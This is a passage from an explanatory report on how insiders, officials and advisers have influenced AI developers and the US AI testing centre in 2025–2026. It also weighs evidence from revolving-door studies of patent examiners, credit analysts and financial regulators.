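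Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000 for his help. A jury convicted him in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. According to prosecutors, Alzabarah looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Twitter confronted him in December 2015, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. He has never stood trial, so the charges against him are unproven.

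The Saudi government found two men at Twitter who already had access and offered them money. This took months, while a planted employee might have needed years to reach a useful job. Neither man held a senior position. Alzabarah's job did not require him to look at users' private information, but he could do so through Twitter's systems.

A state could recruit people at an AI developer in the same way. Many people tell chatbots things they would not post on social media, so these conversations could be even more useful to a secret police force than Twitter's records were. The two Saudi agents read data and passed it on, which did not require the authority to make decisions. They are not known to have tried to change how Twitter worked.

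### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges and seizures over a North Korean government scheme in which workers used other people's identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Most were there to earn wages for the government, which is under heavy sanctions. But prosecutors said that one worker also took export-controlled files from a Californian defence contractor that develops equipment using AI. No public case involves a North Korean worker at a frontier AI developer, but the scheme shows that a government can get people hired at many technology companies at once.

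Most of the recent disputes at AI developers are between competitors. xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of taking its secrets when he left for OpenAI, and sued OpenAI as well. In June 2026 a judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether Li took files on his own initiative.

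OpenAI has since made a similar complaint against Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in October OpenAI alleged that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased product and given the information to Apple. Apple had already made nearly identical allegations in the case. No court has yet decided who is right.

Companies can legally get much of what they want from each other's employees by hiring them, so a company that can offer enough money may have little need for a spy. The new employer can use an engineer's general skill and years of experience as long as it does not use protected secrets. In June 2017, while still on OpenAI's board, Musk hired one of its leading researchers, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla.

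### Did anyone turn to a position after failing to get the technology?

No documented case fits this pattern fully. Musk followed almost the reverse order. He sought control of OpenAI, failed, and later built competing technology at xAI. Ding already had his job when he began to steal. China's government could regulate ByteDance and Weibo before it bought shares in their subsidiaries.

The Gulf funds fit a little better. From 2023, American export rules limited how many advanced AI chips their countries could buy, and the funds invested in American developers soon afterwards. But their governments also kept negotiating for chips and funded their own AI models, and the funds had an obvious financial reason to invest in some of the world's fastest-growing companies. Nobody has accused the funds of trying to steal a model before they invested.

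The Saudi operation at Twitter comes closest, although it concerned users' data and not AI. Saudi authorities could ask Twitter for information about its users, and the company could refuse. Prosecutors said the authorities had made such requests about some of the accounts Alzabarah looked up. The officials may have turned to employees because Twitter refused their requests, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the refusals came first. The officials also wanted information, not a say in how Twitter worked.

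North Korea's hackers continue to break into companies while its workers apply for jobs at them. A worker who gets caught may threaten to publish whatever he has copied.

These cases probably overrepresent insider theft relative to misuse of authority, because copying 2,000 pages leaves records that a prosecutor can show a jury, while misused authority can look like ordinary work.

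## What can a person decide from inside government?

In the United States, one senior official can shut an AI developer out of military work or make it withdraw a model, but no official has an ordinary power to tell a company how to train its models. The government's main powers apply to what a company sells, exports or releases. An official who wants to change a model's behaviour therefore usually has to threaten something else the company values and then bargain.

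### Who holds which power

| Power | Who holds it | How they used it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new models | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department; since June also the Treasury and two security agencies, for hacking ability | Tested models that companies shared voluntarily |
| Buying AI | Each agency for its own purchases; the president can direct them all | Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products |
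| Supply-chain designations | The defence secretary, for military work | Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk |
| Export licences | The commerce secretary | Howard Lutnick restricted two Anthropic models |
| Executive orders | The president | Trump set up a new process for testing models |
| Appointments | The president and heads of departments | Officials replaced the head of the testing centre after four days |

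Testing has the least legal force. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no developer or federal agency has to act on findings from CAISI, the testing centre. The administration still delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. OpenAI probably saw little to gain from defying officials who also control contracts and export licences.

Trump's executive order of 2 June gave other agencies a part in testing. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified way to measure how good models are at hacking. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", which gives them a say in which companies the process covers. The NSA's director decides when to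 share the test results with developers.

People who draft such orders also make important choices. The signed version lets companies voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*), so someone editing the order cut the testers' maximum time by two thirds.

Officials can also influence the government's own use of AI, which draws less publicity. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) compares how the Biden and Trump administrations used executive orders, memos from the White House budget office and a council of agencies' chief AI officers. The Trump administration has prioritized getting agencies to adopt AI faster.

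A single member of Congress, like a single company director, can ask awkward questions but needs a majority to change anything.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted a directive for the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) note in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither post cited any legal authority.

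The formal letters arrived on 4 March. They invoked two different statutes, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (“Department of War” is the administration's name for the Defense Department). Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court.

In California, federal judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, and in August the court found the first designation illegal. It held that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company the chance to respond that the Constitution requires. The court added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

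Anthropic lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security work. The majority treated a developer's ordinary control over its own model as a possible security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

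The two rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. But the Pentagon needs only one valid designation, so for now it can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Defense Department work. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's side argued that a government unhappy with a model could choose not to buy it, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. In that case, Anthropic would have lost one customer. The designation also affects its sales to that customer's contractors, and Anthropic says it harms the company's reputation.

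Hegseth's power had limits. Anthropic sued instead of dropping its two restrictions, and in April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model anyway. But Hegseth could act faster than the courts. He announced the designation in a social media post, and the appeals court didn't rule on it until almost seven months later. A smaller company might not have been able to wait that long.

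### The export letter of June 2026

On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the document as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence without creating a rule for everyone else. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

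News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not have to.

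The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic took both models down, so Americans lost access too. Two weeks later Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, and the following week he lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to DW. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a further commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models. Officials had used their power over exports to gain some influence over model releases, although federal law does not directly give them that influence.

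Lutnick signed the letter, but others may have had more influence over it. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. In its account, Lutnick played a smaller part. Transformer may be inclined to favour expert oversight because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the congressional fellowships. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) also describes influence spread across several officials.

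Transformer concludes that evaluations by the government's own testing centre hardly affected what happened. The centre seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic withdrew it, and the centre's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. Anthropic said afterwards that the centre's researchers had judged its safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

### Collin Burns's four days

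The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre would now focus on dangers it could demonstrate, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and would also evaluate foreign models. It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency.

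In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to lead the centre. He lasted four days, and there are two accounts of why.

Slashdot (2026) summarises a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. Burns started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic. One source said some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance.

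Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. The department presented this as a change of plan. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve but did not explain the decision.

Burns may well have been both at work and still filling in forms, so the disagreement is about who removed him and why. The Post's account is more plausible because it gives a reason for dropping someone the government had just hired. Anthropic was suing the government at the time. But the Post's sources were anonymous, and no official has confirmed their explanation.

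Burns had a potential conflict of interest because the centre tests Anthropic's models. He could have recused himself from those tests, but then the centre's director would have had no part in testing some of the world's most capable models. If officials objected to Anthropic's politics rather than to the conflict, recusal would not have satisfied them.

### Chris Fall and the missing reports

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but the department didn't mention that in April when it announced him as the centre's next director. In an August letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna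 counted Fall among the officials the White House had "ousted". The public evidence that Fall was forced out is much weaker than the evidence that Burns was.

NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

By then the public was also learning less about the centre's work. In May the department removed details of its testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June, White House officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was one of these officials.

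One reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help someone misuse them. But Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that the centre's findings helped other researchers and that its work on Chinese models had warned American businesses about unsafe products.

The centre did publish some reports after the June order. NIST (2026) released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered another Chinese model later that month. Officials may have meant to stop only reports on American models, or may have made exceptions. Khanna complained that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In late November the centre's web page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment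 as its news.

### Moving closer to the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. The centre then became CAISSI, but the duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly identical to those from June 2025, apart from the new term.

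The plan to change who directed the staff mattered more. In October a White House official told The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, its parent department had agreed to share control.

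In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, revealed that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report relied on two former officials. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees will change or bury findings, perhaps to please the technology industry. Some evidence supports this fear. Cairncross helped stop the centre's public reports, and under the October plan some of its senior officials would report to him. An informal arrangement also makes responsibility harder to trace, so Congress may not be able to find out who decided to leave out a warning.

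Supporters say that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Being in the Commerce Department had not kept it from being ignored in the dispute over Fable and Mythos. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the White House also did not list it among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities.

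Both sides could be right, because the centre might gain influence inside the government while the public learns less about what it finds. The argument about independence currently has more evidence behind it, since the White House has already stopped reports and, by most accounts, removed a director, while the extra money is still only hoped for.

### Industry influence and political control

Companies and political superiors could both distort a testing centre's work. A company might influence the testers, for example through money, friendship or the prospect of a job. Political superiors might replace the testers or order them to drop a subject.

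Political control is often legitimate because voters elected the president, not the testers. Voters can judge a president who reads that a model is dangerous and allows its release anyway, but they cannot tell what the president knew if an official rewrote the report.

The centre's troubles in 2026 mostly involved political control. Officials seem to have removed Burns because of his industry ties, which is the opposite of letting a company choose its regulator. There is no public evidence that a developer asked for the halt in publication, and OpenAI had called for a stronger centre only a week before news of the halt. None of this meets Wei and colleagues' definition of regulatory capture, which requires industry influence to have caused the result.

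Companies can still influence decisions that political officials control. According to Axios, Bessent was the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. Amazon may have been right, and a company that notices a danger should report it. But when a few senior people make the decisions, a company has fewer people to persuade, and those people may lack the knowledge to challenge what it tells them.

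Rules meant to limit industry influence over AI testing can increase political control over it. Suppose the government bans recent employees of AI developers from testing models, stops granting ethics waivers and lets political appointees dismiss anyone with suspicious industry ties. The ban would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Burns came from Anthropic, and the centre's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. An official who disliked the testers' results could also use their industry ties as grounds to dismiss them.

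A fixed term for the centre's director would make it harder for the White House to repeat what happened to Burns, but also harder to remove a director who had grown too close to the companies. Congress could make the centre more secure by writing its duties into law, as the proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would do. But as long as testing is voluntary, the centre's staff would still depend on the companies' goodwill for access to their models.

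Publishing the results helps against both dangers, because outside researchers can compare the centre's findings with their own. The testers could withhold technical details that would help an attacker and still say how serious the problem was. The June order removed much of this protection.

### What advisers can do without formal power

An adviser cannot sign an export letter or cancel a contract, but can influence the person who does. In June, Axios wrote that Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, although Trump's new order had given his department a role in it. He still persuaded Wiles to take seriously what Mythos might do to the financial system, and she helped reopen communication with Anthropic. Transformer reports that the two then pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access to its models.

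Bessent and Wiles held powerful offices, so companies and colleagues had good reason to respond to them. People with less authority can also achieve a good deal. Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, was part of a team that helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to share new models with the government before release, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*. He had no power to compel the companies. Ryan Baasch, an aide on the president's economic council, worked with Krishnan and Sacks to promote a federal law that would override state AI laws.

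An adviser's influence can also outlast the job. Sacks stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, yet Transformer names him among the people who influenced the June decision about Fable and Mythos. He still sat on the president's council of science advisers, but his access to the president probably mattered more.

This kind of influence depends on somebody powerful continuing to listen. Bessent and Cairncross fell out over how to respond to advanced models. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross was too slow. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his new AI adviser and put him in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). An official who had relied on Bessent to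 reach the president might now have to persuade Clayton instead.

Outsiders also struggle to hold an adviser to account. Anthropic could challenge its designation in court because the Pentagon had made a formal decision under named statutes. A company harmed by what an adviser said against it in a private meeting may never learn what was said, and the adviser would have made no decision for a court to overturn.

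## Do people who move between industry and government change decisions?

People who move between government and industry do change decisions in at least one well-studied job. American patent examiners approve more applications from firms that later hire them. Nobody has measured anything similar among officials who deal with AI. The evidence on AI consists of interviews, news stories and lists of names, which show that people often move between AI companies and governments, but not whether these moves change any decisions.

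### What experts named in 2024

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and others, but not to anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. Each expert saw a table of ways an industry can influence policy and said which mattered most in AI. The final version of the table has 15 mechanisms, and the experts named some far more often than others.

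| Mechanism | What it means | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering attention towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and other direct contact with policymakers | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
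| Status | Policymakers adopting the views of people they look up to | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists or what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to politicians and their staff | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Using procedure to slow officials down | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Threatening a lawsuit or bad publicity to stop a policy | 0 |

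The other five are the revolving door, personal networks, shared group identity, public relations, and influence over private bodies that act like regulators, such as auditors. None of them was among the six that experts named most often.

Experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered. Some did not consider it a major issue at the time. Others expected it to become one after governments passed binding AI rules, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. One thought movement between AI companies and government might reach the scale seen in the defence industry, since a company's survival could depend on how an agency interpreted a single line of law. Another compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, saying that few credible experts on AI policy were both free of industry ties and unlikely to want an industry job later.

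The counts reflect what well-informed people noticed, so they don't measure how much each mechanism changed decisions. Agenda-setting happens in public, through speeches and open letters, while a regulator who goes easy on a future employer is unlikely to mention it. The interviews also took place before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI, so officials had few opportunities to be lenient.

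Even a suggestive example can have an innocent explanation. After Schumer's former top aide became an executive at Microsoft, the company was the only one with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide may have helped, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's biggest investor and would have been an obvious guest anyway.

### A hundred news stories

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, 2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The revolving door appeared in 10 of the articles and made up 4 percent of the instances. Six of the cases were American, three British and one French. In four cases, an official owned part of a company while in public office.

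The articles came from two sources, and the results differed greatly between them. Researchers had collected 25 from their own reading because the articles concerned AI regulation and attempts to influence it. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The revolving door appeared in 6 of the 25 collected articles and 4 of the 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the collected articles and only 2 of the Reuters reports, although lobbyists were surely active during the summits and negotiations.

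A sample like this can show that prominent people have moved between AI companies and governments in several countries, and how people justify weaker rules. The most common argument in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation. But the sample cannot show how many officials move, because the news rarely covers a mid-level tester's new job. Journalists are also more likely to report moves that look suspicious, so the sample leaves out most of the ordinary moves needed for a fair comparison.

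The results also depend on the readers' judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to build a list of mechanisms, but the totals are weak evidence of how common each one is.

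Some of the mechanisms would not count as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition. For example, Birhane and colleagues include companies that ignore existing copyright or privacy law, but a company can break a law without influencing the people who make or enforce it.

### Lists of people who changed jobs

In *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, the technology reporter Goldman (2025) described AI companies as entering the government as well as lobbying it. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on the executive branch, has since tried to list the people involved, with separate trackers for the Biden and Trump administrations.

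By 3 August 2026, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had identified 98 senior Biden officials who had joined the AI industry. Nine days later, the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) put the number at over 100, including 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and 9 at Meta. Many of them now deal with the government they used to work for. Katrina Mulligan, a former Defense Department official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, leads Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.

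Elizabeth Kelly's move is the most relevant to AI testing. She was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested Anthropic's models while she ran it, and she now works for Anthropic, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. Nobody has shown that the institute treated Anthropic more leniently than other companies.

The Revolving Door Project argues that a future Democratic administration should keep the people on its list out of senior posts, especially in AI policy and procurement, and does not claim to be neutral. It defines the AI industry broadly, including chipmakers, consultancies, lobby groups and venture capital firms. It built the list by searching for former officials at these organisations and did not count the senior officials who went elsewhere, so the list cannot show whether AI companies hire more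 former senior officials than banks or arms manufacturers do. The group acknowledges that some people on the list may have wanted to stay in government but lost that chance when the Trump administration cut the civil service.

The Revolving Door Project's list for the Trump administration, *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), takes an even plainer stance. It presents the people whom the group holds responsible for the administration's AI policy. Not all of them have moved between industry and government. Sam Altman is on the list, but the government experience in his entry consists of helping to lead a San Francisco mayor's transition team and working on a military research project as a student.

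Other entries describe moves that are easy to confirm. Sriram Krishnan was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before he advised the White House on AI. Michael Kratsios was chief of staff at Thiel Capital, technology investor Peter Thiel's firm, before becoming the government's chief technology officer in the first Trump administration. He then joined Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and returned in 2025 to run the White House's science and technology office. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that Scott Kupor, another former Andreessen Horowitz partner, now directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

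The group argues that such people explain why the administration's AI policy has suited the industry. But a president who wants light regulation will naturally appoint investors who want it too. Showing that the appointees' old jobs made a difference would require a comparison with appointees who held the same opinions but had never worked in the industry, and the trackers don't include one.

In older industries too, counts of job moves don't show why companies hire former officials. According to Chicago Booth, a watchdog group found that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had filed 789 notices in five years of their plans to represent outside companies before it. Some filed them within days of leaving. The companies could have been rewarding old favours or simply hiring lawyers who knew how the commission worked.

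### Favours or expertise

In 1971 Stigler argued that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them and have it run for their benefit. A well-paid job is one thing a company can offer officials in return. Officials who want such a job may go easy on companies that could hire them, even if no one has made a deal, because they don't want to annoy a possible employer.

The other explanation is that companies and governments both need people who understand the technology and the rules. An official who hopes to be hired for expertise has a reason to do the job well, and perhaps to be strict, because finding a company's mistakes shows skill. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had fought cybercrime. Their testimony mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, so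 both explanations may apply to the same person.

Both predict that many people will change jobs, which is why counting the moves cannot separate them. They make different predictions about other things.

| What researchers can observe | If officials do favours | If employers want expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about a future employer | More lenient than decisions about similar firms | About the same |
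| Years when firms are hiring | More leniency | No change |
| Who gets hired | The lenient | The skilled, including the strict |
| Quality of decisions about a future employer | Worse | As good or better |

### Patent examiners

The best evidence for favours comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. A patent gives an inventor a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, and an examiner decides how much protection each application deserves. Many examiners leave after a few years to join the law firms that file the applications.

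*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them, and those examiners to the firms that later hired them. The patent office suits this kind of study because each specialised unit distributes applications among its examiners more or less at random, so examiners can't pick easy cases from a favourite firm. Busy supervisors also tend to approve whatever an examiner decides, so the outcome reflects one person's choice.

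Examiners granted 8.5 to 11.9 more patents per 100 applications to the firms that later hired them, an increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent. The lower figures come from the strictest analysis, which compares how the same examiner treated different firms and accounts for some firms filing better applications than others.

This gap alone doesn't prove that examiners were doing favours, as a simplified version of Tabakovic and Wollmann's model shows:

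*y* = *θx* + *d*

Here *y* is how much protection an examiner gives a firm, *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there, and *d* is how much protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves. If *θ* is greater than zero, wanting the job makes the examiner more lenient. But *x* and *d* may rise together. An examiner who receives excellent applications from a firm may approve them, come to admire the firm and then apply for a job there. The firm would get more patents even if *θ* were zero.

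Tabakovic and Wollmann used four further tests to rule this out:

- They looked at neighbouring firms. An examiner who hopes to work in a particular place can't know which firm there will have a vacancy, so it makes sense to please several. Examiners granted about 5 more patents per 100 applications to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, even with the employer itself left out.
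- They compared good and bad years for finding a job. The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 7.4 patents per 100 applications when private employment was growing weakly, and 16 when it was growing strongly.
- They found out where the examiners had studied. People often take jobs near their old university, and the examiners who later left were more lenient to firms near theirs. They had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so good applications could not have caused the preference. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern.
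- They counted how often later patents cited the ones in the study, a common but rough measure of quality. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations.

Expertise alone is unlikely to explain this combination of results. If the firms had simply filed better applications, their patents should have received more citations, but they received fewer.

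But the examiners who left weren't worse at their jobs in general. The other patents they granted received 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' did. The hope of a private job may attract talented people to the patent office or make them work harder. Partly for this reason, Tabakovic and Wollmann caution against using their results alone to justify restricting where examiners can work next.

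The effect on the patent system as a whole was also limited. Examiners who later joined a firm handled only 7 percent of the applications, and most of those did not come from their future employers.

### Analysts, bank regulators and prosecutors

Credit analysts show a similar but weaker bias. They work for private agencies that rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some later join companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, because a real improvement in a company's finances should have raised both. The analysts rated their future employers higher before they moved, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). Elisabeth Kempf found a bias of about the same size in another group of analysts, who were more accurate than their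 colleagues overall.

Like the patent examiners, Kempf's analysts were good at their work except when it involved a future employer. It is less clear that the results for analysts apply to officials, because government agencies don't compete for customers. A rating agency can lose customers if investors stop trusting it, which gives it a reason to catch biased analysts.

Studies of bank regulators have mostly supported the expertise explanation. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) traced regulators' careers through a large collection of public CVs and compared their moves with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was heavy, the opposite of what we would expect if they earned those jobs by being lenient. This is perhaps because banks facing strict regulators want staff who understand the rules.

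That doesn't rule out favours. Even if a state's regulators were strict with most banks, one regulator could protect a future employer without it showing in statewide figures. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect such favours because they knew which firm hired each examiner and how that examiner had treated it.

DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases and found that the law firms defending accused companies tended to hire the tougher SEC lawyers. This is good evidence that toughness can help a career, but the researchers did not test whether an SEC lawyer was gentler with clients of the firm that later hired them.

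Shive and Forster (2017) found that financial firms' measured risk fell soon after they hired former regulators. This supports the view that the firms were paying for expertise, since a firm that had bought lenient treatment would more likely have used it to take bigger risks. It is weaker evidence that the hires caused the drop, because a firm that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former regulator as part of the same plan.

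These results need not contradict each other. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) also notes that the reported effects differ between agencies. An examiner who decides many cases alone has many chances to do a favour unnoticed, while a prosecutor's skill is visible in court.

### Lobbyists who lose their senator

Former officials can also sell the contacts they made in government. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24 percent and stayed lower. Their knowledge of the law and their clients' business had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator.

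The drop does not show that the access changed any votes, because clients may pay for meetings that achieve nothing. The remaining 76 percent may not all have been payment for expertise, since the lobbyists probably had other contacts too.

Something similar may have happened to AI companies when the presidency changed hands. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic aggravated Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several former Biden staff. At the time, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. People with contacts in one administration can be of little use to a company under the next, and hiring them can even count against it.

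### Testers whose findings bind nobody

Like patent examiners, staff at an AI testing centre assess the companies most likely to hire them. Their incentive to favour those companies may be stronger than it is for examiners, who can choose among many law firms, because only a few companies need specialists in testing the most capable models. The pay gap is also larger. Patent examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and a patent lawyer can start at up to $160,000 in private practice. A frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times that.

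*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid innovation, companies' superior knowledge and the concentration of resources in a few firms make AI especially prone to capture. Governments that lack expertise have to ask for it from companies that have their own interests. This is a good reason to expect a problem, but we can't infer from it how large the effect on testers would be.

AI companies have less reason to reward government testers for favourable reports than firms have to reward patent examiners for granting patents. A patent is immediately valuable to the firm that receives it, but usually nobody has to act on a report from the Commerce Department's testing centre. The difference is smaller when officials treat a voluntary test as a condition of release, as they seem to have done when they delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

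The expertise explanation should also be more persuasive in AI testing than in patents. Developers test their own models and need people who are good at finding flaws, so a government tester who discovers a serious one has given them a reason to hire her. But a company may be less inclined to hire her if her report delays a release or embarrasses the company. Any bias would therefore probably affect the wording of conclusions, or the choice of which dangers to investigate, more than the results of individual tests. Such bias is hard to detect because a report that finds no danger looks the same whether or not the testers searched thoroughly.

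The patent results are even less informative about people who come into government from industry, such as Krishnan and Kratsios, or Collin Burns, whom the White House removed after four days. The examiners were lenient to firms they hoped to join, whereas someone who has already worked for a company may share its outlook, still have friends there or expect to return. CLS Blue Sky Blog mentions research suggesting that the revolving door may expose SEC regulators to cultural biases, but none of the larger studies measures how an official's former employer fares.

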